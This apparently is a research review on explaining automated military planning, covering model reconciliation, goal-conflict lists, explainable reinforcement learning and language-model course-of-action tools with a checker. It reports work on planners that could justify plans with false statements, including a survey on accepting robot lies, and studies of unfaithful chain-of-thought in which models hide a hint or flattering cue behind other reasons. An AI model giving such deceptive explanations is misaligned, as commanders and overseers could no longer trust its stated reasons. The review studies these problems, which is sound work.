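The planner's explanations stay true to its own model only because the programmers wrote that rule into the search. Chakraborti and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that without the rule, a planner could explain its plans with statements that are false in its own model. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) again uses the example of a damaged building. A rescuer takes a roundabout route because rubble blocks several passages, and a teammate with the old map asks why. An honest answer has to list all the blocked passages. Falsely saying that one particular door is blocked would be shorter and would justify the route just as well.

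The same thing would work against the commander with out-of-date figures. Two true corrections were needed to justify the planner's chain for good, but one false statement, "the radar aircraft is not available", would be enough, because the drone and the fighter would then be the best remaining chain. It would also work against the commander who knows about the cloud, because it removes the alternative that the cloud makes better. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives a more benign example, a personal assistant that tells its owner white lies to encourage healthy eating.

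Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk whether lying was acceptable in a rescue team. One group judged lies to a human teammate, another judged a robot that lied to a human, and a third judged lies to a robot. Respondents were fairly receptive to a false explanation, and about 60 percent of the third group approved of it. Approval fell when the question added that the teammate would find out, except when the teammate was a robot. Across all the scenarios, respondents split into two camps, for and against. Because they were online respondents judging an imaginary rescue, their answers are a poor guide to what a commander would tolerate from planning software.

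A deliberate falsehood is easier to detect than an honest error in the model. An auditor or a separate program can check each statement in an explanation against the planner's model and flag any that does not appear there. This check would flag the claim about the radar aircraft but not the 0.9, which is in the model.

### Letting the commander correct the planner

An explanation that names the disputed fact also lets the commander correct it. Chakraborti and colleagues mentioned in 2017 that the person might respond by changing the robot's model, but they worked only on changing the person's. Later work treats the exchange as a dialogue. Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, let the two sides exchange arguments, although the aim is still for the user to understand the system's decision. Moorman, Zhao and colleagues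 (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, drop the assumption that either side starts with a correct model. In their framework, a conversation through a language model updates both sides' models.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that resolves differences between what a user and a robot assume, built for a wheelchair with a robot arm. When the user asks why the robot cannot do something, a language model searches the robot's stored knowledge for the reason, such as an object missing from the robot's list or a precondition recorded as unmet. If the explanation is wrong, the user can object, for instance with "But the microwave is open!", and the software overwrites the robot's record.

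Besch and colleagues tested the parts of this system on 40 short scenes, running each three times. The explanations were right every time when the robot had failed to detect an object, and 79 percent of the time when it had a wrong precondition. Many of the mistakes came from labels such as the product name of a kitchen cabinet, which the language model took for a bag. A short glossary raised the 79 percent to 92 percent. Military databases are full of similar labels. One of the researchers and the language model itself did the grading, and the team has not yet run a user study.

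In the launcher example, the commander would lower the claimed 0.9, and the planner would then recommend the radar aircraft, the satellite and the missile battery. The commander doesn't need to know that the true figure is 0.3, because any value below 0.7 leads to the same plan. The screen would show the radar chain as an improvement, from 0.24 to 0.56, instead of a loss.

Besch and colleagues built a system that accepts corrections about the current situation but not about how the world works in general. They say general corrections often require experts. A commander could tell such a planner that a particular drone will probably fail today, but could not add the general rule that cloud blocks cameras.

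The commander can also be wrong. The drone might fly below the cloud, in which case overruling the planner lowers the chance of success from 0.72 to 0.56. Accepting the planner's figure when the cloud does block the camera lowers it by twice as much, from 0.56 to 0.24. Overruling the planner is therefore better if the commander thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the cloud is in the way. The planner could calculate this threshold for any disputed figure and display it beside the explanation.

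## How can a system show which goals conflict, or why no plan exists?

A commander can accept all of the planner's figures and still set goals that no plan can meet together. Suppose the commander wants the radar aircraft to confirm the launcher, the strike to finish within 20 minutes, and the probability of success to be at least 0.6. The available chains can meet any two of these goals but not all three. The radar aircraft, satellite and missile battery finish in 17 minutes but succeed with probability 0.56. Replacing the battery with the fighter raises the probability to 0.64 and the time to 23 minutes. The drone, satellite and fighter take 16 minutes and succeed with probability 0.72, but this chain leaves out the radar aircraft.

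A single alternative plan, such as the radar chain with 0.56, would show the commander only one possible trade-off. *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* (Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues, 2020) adds that a second plan may differ from the first in ways unrelated to the question. The paper's method describes what all plans that satisfy the commander's request have in common. In this example, it would explain that using the radar means giving up either the deadline or the 0.6 requirement.

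### Minimal conflicts

Eifler and colleagues call any statement that is true or false of a whole plan a plan property. The commander's three wishes are plan properties, and so is "the fighter stays free for another mission". Let W be the set of wishes and Π the set of plans that satisfy everything the commander treats as fixed. A set C ⊆ W is a minimal conflict if

no plan in Π meets every wish in C, but for each wish w in C, some plan in Π meets all of C \ {w}.

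The second condition excludes irrelevant wishes. If we added "Use the satellite" to the three wishes above, the set would still be impossible to satisfy, but the satellite has nothing to do with the conflict.

If a minimal conflict C is split into any two parts, A and B, every plan that meets all of A must fail at least one wish in B. The same conflict therefore explains why the plan does not use the radar, why a plan that uses the radar and meets the deadline falls short of 0.6, and why a plan that uses the radar and reaches 0.6 is late. In an example from Eifler and colleagues, a truck with 13 units of fuel can deliver any two of three packages but not all three. With 16 units, it can deliver all three.

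With more wishes, the conflicts start to overlap. If the commander also wants to keep the fighter free, there are two minimal conflicts:

- the radar, the 20 minutes and the 0.6
- the radar, the 0.6 and the free fighter

The commander then needs to know which wishes to drop. A minimal correction is a set of wishes that makes the rest achievable when dropped, with none dropped needlessly. It has to include at least one wish from every conflict. Vasileiou and colleagues trace this relationship to a 1987 paper by Raymond Reiter, who called such sets diagnoses. Here the commander can drop the radar, drop the 0.6, or drop both the deadline and the free fighter. These three options are probably more useful to the commander than the two conflicts.

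### How the software finds them, and what it costs

The simplest method first searches for a plan that meets all the wishes. If none exists, the software removes each wish in turn and runs the planner again, and it keeps removing wishes only from sets that still fail. A set is a minimal conflict if no plan can meet it but every smaller set inside it can be met. For the four wishes above, this takes 10 planner calls, compared with 16 for testing every possible set. The software can also start with no wishes and add them, which is faster when only small sets are achievable.

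In the worst case, the number of planner calls doubles with each new wish. Nineteen wishes form 524,288 sets, and testing them all at one second per call would take about six days. Answering a question about one wish takes less computation, because the software can treat that wish as fixed and search only among the others. On standard planning problems, Eifler and colleagues found the complete list reasonably feasible to compute and a single question significantly easier to answer.

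The repeated calls waste effort because each one explores much the same situations. Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues, in *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*, explore them once and work out which sets of wishes are achievable. They tested this on 1,517 problems in which the budget was too small for all the goals. With a budget of three quarters of what the best known full plan cost, the older method found all the conflicts in 522 problems and the best new one in 745, so more than half remained unsolved. With a budget of one quarter, the best new method solved 1,189, because a smaller budget allows fewer plans to explore. They also extended the method to wishes about order, such as delivering one package before another. An officer could use this to ask for jamming to begin before the fighter takes off.

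### When no plan exists at all

If the commander insists on all three goals, the planner finds no plan. That result alone gives the staff little to work with, so researchers have tried several ways to explain it.

A system can look for the smallest change that would make the problem solvable. In their survey, Chakraborti and colleagues describe a method that looks for such changes in the facts of the starting situation and calls them excuses. A system can also look for changes to the requirements. Extending the deadline from 20 to 23 minutes allows the chain of radar aircraft, satellite and fighter, while lowering the required probability by 0.04, to 0.56, allows the chain with the missile battery. Someone has to decide how to weigh minutes against probability before the system can tell which change is smaller. Extending the deadline may also not be a real option, because the 20 minutes came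 from an estimate of when the launcher will drive off. If that estimate is right, a strike after 23 minutes would come after the launcher has left.

The software can also show a simplified version of the problem that already fails. For the launcher, it could leave out the communication links. The radar aircraft and the fighter alone need 22 minutes, and the radar aircraft and the battery reach only 0.56. Adding a link can only make either chain slower, so the full problem has no solution either. A commander can check both calculations without a computer, so this is the easiest of the explanations to verify.

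For problems in which quantities such as fuel change continuously, *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) looks for a point that every valid plan must pass through, such as a doorway between the start and the goal. If the doorway is unreachable, the explanation can leave out everything beyond it. Every chain against the launcher must similarly pass through the moment when a weapon receives the target's position. If an enemy jams both the satellite and the relay aircraft, no chain can reach that point, whichever weapon is chosen.

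People may also propose part of a plan. *RADAR-X* (2020), a planning interface, searches the user's proposed actions for combinations that no plan can contain and asks the user to remove one. It can also find the largest combinations that do work and ask which the user prefers. For example, a commander might propose the radar aircraft, the relay aircraft and the fighter, with the deadline fixed at 20 minutes. No plan can include both the radar aircraft and the fighter, but the relay aircraft can go with either. This search also takes rapidly more computation as the user's proposal grows.

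Chakraborti and colleagues also mention formal certificates, which prove that a problem has no solution. They consider these too complicated for end users but useful to people who build and debug planning software.

### What happened when people used the lists

In the first trial, reported in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, Eifler and Hoffmann (2020) asked six planning researchers to plan package deliveries with 11 wishes, each worth some points. The three who could ask why the plan did not meet a wish all reached 9 points out of a possible 14, after about six attempts on average. Of the others, one gave up early and two averaged 8.5 points after all ten attempts. The trial was too small to establish a benefit. But almost everyone began by choosing a set of wishes that no plan could meet, and most complained that they could not ask why it was impossible, because the tool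 at that point explained only plans that existed.

In 2022, *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, a much larger study by Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, recruited 100 online volunteers through Prolific for each of three tasks. Only half could ask questions. Each wish again carried points, and higher totals earned a bonus. When a participant asked about adding a wish to those already chosen, the software answered yes if this was possible and otherwise listed what they would have to give up. If the chosen wishes were impossible together, it listed the conflicts.

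| Task | Wishes | Minimal conflicts | Did people with explanations score higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family afternoon | 13 | 25 | Yes, significantly throughout the 30 minutes |
| Package transport | 15 | 37 | Yes, significantly from 15 minutes on |
| Mars rover | 14 | 102 | No significant difference (p = 0.88 at the end) |

The gain disappeared in the task with the most conflicts, where people presumably needed the most help. Experience may matter, since participants who had done an earlier task did better on the rover task than newcomers who had the same explanations. Even among these experienced participants, the advantage from explanations was not significant at the end (p = 0.40 for the difference in means). But participants rated the explanations at about 6 out of 7 in all three tasks, so their ratings did not show where the explanations failed to help.

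The researchers also excluded people in the explanation group who had not asked any questions. They could not do the same in the other group, which had no way to ask questions. People who ignore a tool may also take less care over the task, so excluding them from only one group could account for part of the gains.

None of the participants planned such missions for a living. Eifler, Brandao and colleagues write in *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, an earlier version of the study with 40 people per task, that NASA employees would have been ideal for the rover task but could not be used for administrative reasons. The study also measured how well people traded one wish against another. All the plans were valid, so it doesn't show how often people would catch a flawed one.

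### A language model between the user and the conflicts

Fouilhé and colleagues also used goal conflicts in their study comparing a language-model chat with a menu of questions. The 19 wishes in the study produced 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections, too many to read in the 15 minutes allowed. The researchers therefore gave the language model both lists for each question and let it choose or summarize what to mention. The question types came from future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company and included "How can I make the task solvable?" as well as the usual "why not".

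Chat users asked an average of 11.4 questions, half as many as the 22.8 asked by users who picked from a menu. But a single typed question, such as "Can I add any other goals?", could trigger many computations, so the 11.4 questions led to about 42 computations. Chat users who asked more questions tended to score higher (r = 0.33), while menu users showed no such pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues interpret this as a sign that engaging with the chat helps, but more motivated participants may have both asked more and planned better.

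Participants saw which wishes each plan met but not the plan itself, so they could not have noticed a bad step. The study therefore does not show whether a conversation about goals helps people inspect a plan.

The researchers also switched off the component that turns a newly typed wish into a formula, to give everyone the same task. Its accuracy is therefore untested, and a mistranslation would be hard to spot. A language model might translate "use the radar" as "the radar aircraft flies at some point". If several sensors can fly at once, the planner could then send up the radar aircraft while the drone did the work, and the software would report that all three of the commander's wishes are compatible. The interface shows users how it has understood a question before it answers. A commander would need the same for every new wish, worded precisely enough to reveal such an error.

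### Flaws that a list of conflicts can and cannot expose

These lists of conflicting goals are best at exposing a wrong objective, because the software computes them without using the objective. In the drifting ship example, suppose a staff enters the wishes "two fighters stay close to the ship" and "destroy at least eight attackers". If the software reports that they conflict, the commander can see that the plan gave up the ship's escort to destroy more aircraft. This works only if someone thinks to enter the escort as a wish.

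The lists can also expose an incomplete search. In the jamming example, the program that assigned support one strike at a time produced a plan with 1.1 expected successes. If an officer added the wish "at least 1.4 expected successes", software that checked every assignment would show that it is achievable. Reporting a false conflict is a more dangerous error. One plan is enough to prove that its wishes are compatible, but proving a conflict requires ruling out every possible plan. If the software treats a planner's timeout as proof that no plan exists, it can report a false conflict, and the commander may give up something achievable. The display should separate "proved impossible" from "found nothing in time".

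Wrong data can also produce false conflicts. If the radar aircraft actually takes 8 minutes, not the 12 in the data, the chain with the satellite and the fighter takes 19 minutes and succeeds with probability 0.64, which meets all three wishes. A list that only names the wishes does not show that the conflict depends on those four minutes. An excuse is more useful here because it names a fact that the commander can check. If the software reports that a strike would be possible with a missile in the battery, a commander who knows that the battery has four can tell that the data are wrong.

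The most damaging errors come from factors missing from the model. Under cloud, the drone's chain with the fighter has a 0.24 probability of success, and no chain can both meet the deadline and reach 0.6. A model without weather still shows those two goals as compatible and identifies the radar as the source of the conflict. A commander who therefore dropped the radar would be left with the sensor that cannot see the target. Some volunteers in the 2022 study wanted to question the model itself. In the group that received no explanations, 14 percent of the suggestions for useful explanations concerned what the model allowed, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect.

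Lists of conflicts also go out of date. Fouilhé and colleagues computed all of theirs before the study because the computation takes a long time, which works as long as nothing changes. If the fighter's airfield closes, the radar goal and the 0.6 goal conflict whatever the deadline, because only the battery is left. A list prepared an hour earlier would still include waiting until minute 23 as a solution, even though the fighter can no longer take off.

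## Can plans from learned policies and language models be explained?

Replanning, model reconciliation and lists of conflicts all start from a written planning model, which a learned policy doesn't have. The policy is a function that takes in a situation and returns an action, π(s) = a, and it stores what it has learned about aircraft, weapons and deadlines as numerical weights. Its developers chose the reward that guided its training, but the policy may not pursue that reward in every situation. A language model also consists of weights, and it produces a plan a few characters at a time. Neither has a list of goals to which software could add "the radar aircraft has flown", or a list of statements that software could compare with the commander's.

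A staff could still imitate the earlier methods. With a simulator, it could force a policy to send the radar aircraft against the launcher and let the policy choose the remaining steps. But that situation may never have come up in training, and the policy's bad choices afterward would make the commander's idea look worse than it is. A language model will readily write a plan that uses the radar aircraft, but nobody could be sure that the plan works or is the best one that uses the aircraft. Even a hundred failed attempts by the model to meet three wishes at once would not prove that the wishes conflict.

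### Learned policies

One remedy is to build a second, readable model beside the policy. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, argue that a policy alone cannot answer "why not" questions, because the answers concern events that never happened. For an agent that played a reduced version of StarCraft II with four actions, they drew a graph by hand showing which of nine quantities in the game affect which others, and through which action. Supply depots, for example, allow a larger army, and a larger army destroys more enemy units and buildings. While the agent trained, they used regression on data from its games to estimate the strength of each effect.

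If a user asks why the agent built a supply depot and not a barracks, the software traces the effects of both actions to the final goal and reports where they differ. In the paper's example, the agent has one depot and the model estimates that three would be best, while the number of barracks is already right. The software answers that the agent was adding depots to destroy more of the enemy. To keep the answer short, it names only the first and last links in the chain of effects.

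Madumal and colleagues tested these answers on 120 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants watched clips of the agent, asked questions about them, and then predicted its next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one. Participants with the causal explanations averaged 10.9 out of 16, significantly more than the 8.5 averaged by those without any explanation (p = 0.006). Answering "I don't know" every time would have earned 8. A more detailed version of the causal graph did not help significantly, and none of the explanations significantly changed trust in the agent.

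The causal model describes the game and assumes that the agent acts to bring about the effects in the graph. Druce and colleagues' Amidar agent, which had memorized its moves, would have broken that assumption, and an explanation from a causal model of Amidar might have wrongly said that the agent dodged enemies on purpose. Madumal and colleagues partly guard against this by checking how often the causal model correctly predicts the agent's next action. In StarCraft II, the best version was right 95 percent of the time. For a simulated two-legged walker, no version got above 57 percent, so an explanation drawn from that model would deserve little trust.

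Someone also has to draw the graph, unless software can learn it from data. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) describes software that does this, which would matter for a battle with hundreds of quantities. A graph drawn by hand can omit weather, just as a planning model can, and software can include weather only if someone recorded it.

Reward bars split the agent's predicted score into parts. The agent adds up these parts to choose its action, so the bars must match the preferences it acts on. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) contrasts the bars with saliency maps, which other software computes afterwards and which may misrepresent the agent. In its user studies, the bars substantially improved people's understanding of the agent's preferences.

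The bars can still contain wrong predictions. The misplaced penalties for friendly damage in Anderson and colleagues' study came from the agent's training, when it sometimes attacked at random to explore. It had stopped by the time of the study, but its estimates still included the penalties from those attacks. The bars also don't show what the agent attends to. At one decision its own health was the key factor, and every participant who had only the bars predicted the wrong target. Having both bars and saliency maps slowed participants by more than the expected delays from the two displays combined. These participants ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

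### Showing the situation the agent expected

Some agents learn to predict the effects of their actions, and researchers can use those predictions to explain them. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, start from an agent with a world model, a learned estimate of the next situation given the current one and an action:

Pr(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).

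When a user names an action the agent should have taken, this model predicts the situation that would have followed. The researchers then trained a second model on the same experience in reverse order:

Pr(s_t | s_{t+1}, a_t).

Given the predicted outcome and the action the user wanted, the method generates a picture of the situation that would have come before. This shows the user how the world would have had to look for the agent to take that action. The information is useful to someone who cannot retrain the agent but may be able to change the situation.

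In a randomized study, 70 people recruited through Prolific tried to work out why a simulated robot had failed to make coffee. The recipes called for odd ingredients such as lava, so that participants could not rely on common sense. The researchers had trained each robot in one fixed layout and then changed something, which made it fail. All participants saw a video of the failure and four snapshots. A group of 37 also saw, beside each snapshot, a picture of what the robot had expected. Participants then picked an object from one list and what had happened to it from another, with a 1 in 16 chance of guessing correctly.

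| What the researchers changed | Correct cause, with pictures | Correct cause, without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| All four scenarios | 65% | 27% |

The difference was significant in every scenario. Participants with the pictures took no longer (about three and a half minutes per scenario in both groups) and reported a lower workload.

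The effect is large, but the task was narrow. Participants knew that the robot had failed and that something in its surroundings was the reason, and the extra pictures let them look for differences. A commander reviewing a plan does not know whether it has a flaw. Singh and colleagues also deliberately made the agents brittle so that each failure had a single visible cause. Participants with the pictures reported more trust in the agent, even though it had failed in every scenario they watched.

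The method could nonetheless expose a flaw that the planning-model methods miss. For example, a policy trained on simulated battles under clear skies might send the camera drone under cloud. If its input includes images of the sky, the picture of what it expected might show clear weather, and a commander could see the mismatch without anyone having written a rule about cloud. The picture cannot show weather if the policy's input contains none. It is also a learned guess, which gets less reliable far from the situations in training. Developers with a simulator can test the picture by putting the agent in the situation it shows and checking whether the agent then acts as the user wanted.

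### Language models that write courses of action

Language models seem to avoid this difficulty because they can write out their reasons. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes a US Army Research Laboratory system in which the commander enters the mission, terrain and forces, and a language model returns courses of action within seconds. The prompt contains short excerpts from military doctrine and requires exactly one command for every friendly unit. Each plan must include an overview explaining why it is feasible, acceptable, suitable and different from the others. These are standard military tests for a course of action.

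The prompt's template puts this overview before the list of units and their commands. A language model writes in order, so if it follows the template, it writes the argument that the plan is feasible before it assigns any unit a task. Similarly, the user sees a map and a summary, suggests changes in ordinary language and approves a plan before the software simulates the battle and reports scores and casualties. A commander would want those figures before approving.

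Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a version of StarCraft II in which a task force had to cross a river and seize an objective. Even without human feedback, the text-only system scored higher on average than earlier programs that had learned the scenario by reinforcement learning. After feedback, the best version came within 3.4 percent of a human expert's average score. Its plans led to more friendly losses than those of the other methods, probably because each unit kept its first order until the end. The feedback was the same two instructions for every plan, and the researchers did not test whether the overviews helped anyone judge a plan.

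In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, the South Korean researchers Park, Shim and Kim (2026) call explainable AI essential throughout such a system, especially when the commander selects a plan. Their interface would show how the software derived each predicted outcome, in which phase of the operation an advantage or disadvantage appeared, and what might need adjusting. A commander with all this information could find many flaws in a plan. But the paper proposes an architecture and does not test whether the language models and simulations in it could supply such explanations.

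### Stated reasons and actual reasons

A language model generates the written justification for its plan, and that justification may not describe how the model reached the plan. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it names the factors that produced the answer. Many recent models write out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so researchers can test how often that text is faithful.

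Researchers usually test whether a model's explanation is faithful by asking it a question, asking again with a hint that points to one of the answers, and looking at the cases in which the answer changes to match the hint. The hint must have caused the change, so a faithful explanation would mention it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The share of changed answers in which the model's reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across the models. Young took the hints from an earlier study led by Yanda Chen, in which the rates were 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

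The rate also differs between the reasoning text and the final answer. By a keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young interprets this as suppression, though a short answer may leave out most things anyway. In either case, a commander who reads only the final course of action sees the less faithful text.

One kind of hint in the test exploits a model's tendency to agree with its user, and the 12 models acknowledged the hint in only 53.9 percent of the answers it affected. A staff officer who types that the general likes the fighter gives the same kind of hint. The model might then choose the fighter for that reason but justify the choice by the fighter's hit probability, and the general would take the plan as independent support for that preference.

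Exam questions differ greatly from military plans, and the measured rates are rough. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. But unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines ordinary yes-or-no questions, where one sign of it is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different arguments. Models trained to reason at length did better but were not entirely faithful. A staff could use this check by asking whether the northern route is safer than the southern one, and then, in a fresh session, whether the southern one is safer.

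*Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites studies of systems that plan and act in which the stated plans and reasons did not determine the outcome and were plausible justifications given afterward. Other evidence suggests that written reasoning does steer action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment in text-based grid worlds in which researchers inserted part of the reasoning from a different decision, then forced the model to act. The model's action followed the inserted text. The experiments also suggest that models sometimes fail because they do not turn relevant information they have into the right action. A language model could therefore correctly state that the strike has 20 minutes and still propose a kill chain that takes 23.

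How much an unfaithful justification matters depends on what the commander wants to know. It can still be a sound argument for a plan, just as a lawyer's brief can be right whatever the lawyer's motives. If it includes figures, such as five minutes for the drone and a hit probability of 0.8 for the fighter, the staff can check them without knowing how the model chose the fighter. Faithfulness matters when the justification omits something that influenced the choice, such as the general's preference, because checking the figures would not reveal it.

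### A language model with a checker

Alternatively, a hybrid system can take the explanation from conventional software. A language model proposes a plan, and the software checks it against a written planning model. If the plan is not valid under the planning model, the software identifies the step that fails or the goal that the plan misses, and the language model tries again.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) describes the research that led to this design. Earlier studies found that language models often write plausible-looking plans that fail such a check. Asking a model to criticize its own plans made them worse, while using a reliable external checker improved them.

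Their own experiment tested language models without that help. They gave four models 50 tasks described in ordinary language, ten of them impossible, and used a hidden planning model to check every action. The best combination of model and prompting method solved 78 percent of the solvable tasks when it had to write the whole plan in advance. When the models acted step by step, and a single impermissible action ended the attempt, the best result was 40 percent. The step-by-step agents could in principle have done at least as well by writing the same plan first and then carrying it out, but they mostly acted without checking the current situation. Elaborate prompting methods used 5 to 22 times as much text as a direct request and brought no clear gain.

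The models identified the impossible tasks in fewer than 10 percent of attempts, which is the most worrying result for a commander. If a commander set the three incompatible goals for the launcher strike, a language model that behaved like these would nearly always produce a plan anyway. At least one of the four models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, is a lightweight model from an older generation, so the strongest current models may well do better, but a checker would reject the impossible plan whichever model wrote it.

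A checker also finds errors that readers skim over. The sample plan in COA-GPT's own prompt contains two. One line gives an order to an aviation unit but with an infantry unit's identification number, and another uses a movement command that is not on the prompt's list of permitted commands. A program that compared each line with the list of units and commands would catch both.

But a valid plan may still be a poor one. Suppose a language model proposes using the radar aircraft, the satellite and the fighter against the launcher, with the explanation that radar works in any weather and the fighter is the most accurate weapon. The checker rejects the chain because it is three minutes too late, and the model replaces the fighter with the missile battery. The new chain passes every check but has only a 0.56 probability of success. A chain with a 0.72 probability was available, but to learn this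 the commander needs a planner that searches the same planning model for the best chain overall and for the best chain that includes whatever the commander has in mind.

With such a planner, staff can again use all the methods for explaining search-based plans. The planner can show that the commander's alternative is no better than the proposed plan, although nobody can reliably show that a language model or a learned policy would never have produced that alternative. For a policy, the staff would run it in a simulator, record its actions and submit the list to the planner. The comparison then justifies the plan or exposes its weakness, but does not explain why the policy or the language model chose it.

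The checks differ greatly in how much computing time they need. To check a finished plan for ten launchers, a computer adds ten sets of times and confirms that no aircraft is in two places at once, which takes a tiny fraction of a second. Software can therefore repeat the check whenever an airfield closes or a rule of engagement changes. Finding the best of a billion combinations can take far longer.

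Researchers also reverse the roles, so that the language model translates the commander's words into a planning model or a program, and conventional software uses it to compute the plan. Young notes that this makes the reasoning faithful by construction, because the program that people can read is the one that produced the answer. The method works only for problems that can be expressed this way, and the translation is its weak point. If a language model made the programmer's mistake in the drifting ship example, the planner would compute a correct solution to the wrong problem.

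### What the checker does not know

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues generated their task descriptions from the hidden planning model, so that model was correct by definition. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed people explanations of which step in a robot's plan had failed. Those explanations were also reliable, because the researchers had prepared them from a model that contained everything relevant. A military checker would rely on a model written by staff, and would share all of that model's errors and omissions.

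A language model may account for factors that its checker omits. Its training data includes a great deal about weapons and weather, so it might choose the radar aircraft because of the cloud. A checker without weather would pass that plan as valid, but the comparison would score it 0.16 below the drone and the fighter. If the system then automatically told the language model to find a higher-scoring plan, it would replace the right plan with the wrong one and give the commander a correct calculation in the wrong plan's favor.

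Designers could avoid this by keeping the language model's reasons and displaying them next to the checker's figures. The screen might read "0.56 against 0.72; the proposal cites cloud over the target, which the calculation does not include". The commander could then ask for the weather report to check for cloud, whether or not cloud was the model's real reason for choosing radar.

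## Do explanations help people notice flawed plans?

In the few experiments on reviewing plans, people were better at judging plans when an explanation named the faulty step, and found more of a program's errors when they followed a fixed review procedure. None of them tested whether an explanation based on the planner's own mistaken model works better than no explanation. The participants were online volunteers, students, gamers and software developers, and none of them reviewed a military plan.

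### Catch rate, false rejection rate and trust

Suppose a reviewer sees 100 plans, 30 of them flawed. Let b be the share of plans that are flawed (here 0.3), c the catch rate and f the false rejection rate. Among the plans the reviewer approves, the flawed share is

b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 plans, 30 of which are flawed, and catches half of the flawed plans but also rejects a tenth of the sound ones. The reviewer approves 15 flawed plans and 63 sound ones, so 19 percent of the approved plans are flawed. The table compares this reviewer with three others who received explanations, each with a different effect. All the rates are invented.

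| Effect of the explanation | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Flawed plans approved | Sound plans approved | Flawed share of approved plans | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 10% | 15 | 63 | 19% | 1.3 |
| Makes every plan more persuasive | 35% | 5% | 19.5 | 66.5 | 23% | 1.3 |
| Makes people more suspicious of every plan | 65% | 20% | 10.5 | 56 | 16% | 1.2 |
| Sharpens judgment | 70% | 10% | 9 | 63 | 12.5% | 1.8 |

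The last column is d′ = Φ⁻¹(c) − Φ⁻¹(f), a standard measure from psychology of how well a person can tell flawed plans from sound ones, regardless of how ready they are to reject plans in general. Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve (0.5 becomes 0 and 0.1 becomes −1.28). Only the explanation that sharpens judgment raises d′. The persuasive explanation and the one that makes people suspicious change how many plans people reject but leave d′ about the same.

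Overall accuracy would barely register the harm done by a persuasive explanation, falling from 78 correct judgments in 100 to 77.

Whether a persuasive explanation does more harm than good depends on how often the planner's plans are flawed. If only 3 plans in 100 are flawed, as the 97 percent figure for the best tool in DASH-3 would suggest, a reviewer with the rates in the first row rejects 1.5 flawed plans and 9.7 sound ones, so 87 percent of the rejections are mistakes. With the persuasive explanation, the reviewer would approve 0.45 more flawed plans and reject 4.85 fewer sound ones. That does more good than harm unless approving a flawed plan is more than about 11 times as bad as rejecting a sound one. If 30 plans in 100 are flawed, the same explanation leads the reviewer to approve 4.5 more flawed plans and reject only 3.5 fewer sound ones. It then helps only if approving a flawed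 plan is less bad than rejecting a sound one, which few commanders would accept for a strike.

A researcher cannot tell from a trust questionnaire whether an explanation improved people's judgment or only persuaded them, because ratings could rise just as much in either case. The researcher has to know which plans are flawed, usually by planting the errors, and then count which ones people approve and reject.

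### When the explanation names the faulty step

Chen and colleagues came close to doing this with robot plans. In their task, a robot with two grippers has to carry each ball to the right room. They recruited 30 people through Prolific and showed each person eight plans, two from each of four sources. One source was a conventional planner that searches for the shortest plan and was always right. The other three used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, whose plans in the study were right half the time. One of these gave only the plan, another added an explanation, and the third let participants have the plan rewritten from a step they chose. Participants accepted or rejected each plan and earned a bonus for correct decisions.

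Participants judged 76 percent of the language model's plans correctly when they saw the plans alone and 88 percent when they also saw explanations, a significant difference (p = 0.020). Explanations did not significantly change how much participants trusted the language model, so a trust questionnaire alone would have missed the improvement.

However, the researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and each one included a verdict on the plan. For a flawed plan, it also identified the action that could not be carried out or the ball that ended up in the wrong room. Anyone who believed every explanation would have scored 100 percent, yet participants still misjudged about one plan in eight. The study shows that people make better decisions when a reliable source tells them what is wrong. A planner whose model omits the cloud could not have produced such an explanation.

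Chen and colleagues report only overall accuracy, not how often participants caught flawed plans or rejected sound ones. All the conventional planner's plans were sound, and participants judged 88 percent of them correctly, so they rejected about 12 percent. If they rejected the same share of the language model's sound plans, they caught about 64 percent of its flawed ones when given no explanation. But they trusted the language model less and may have rejected more of its sound plans, in which case they caught more than 64 percent of the flawed ones.

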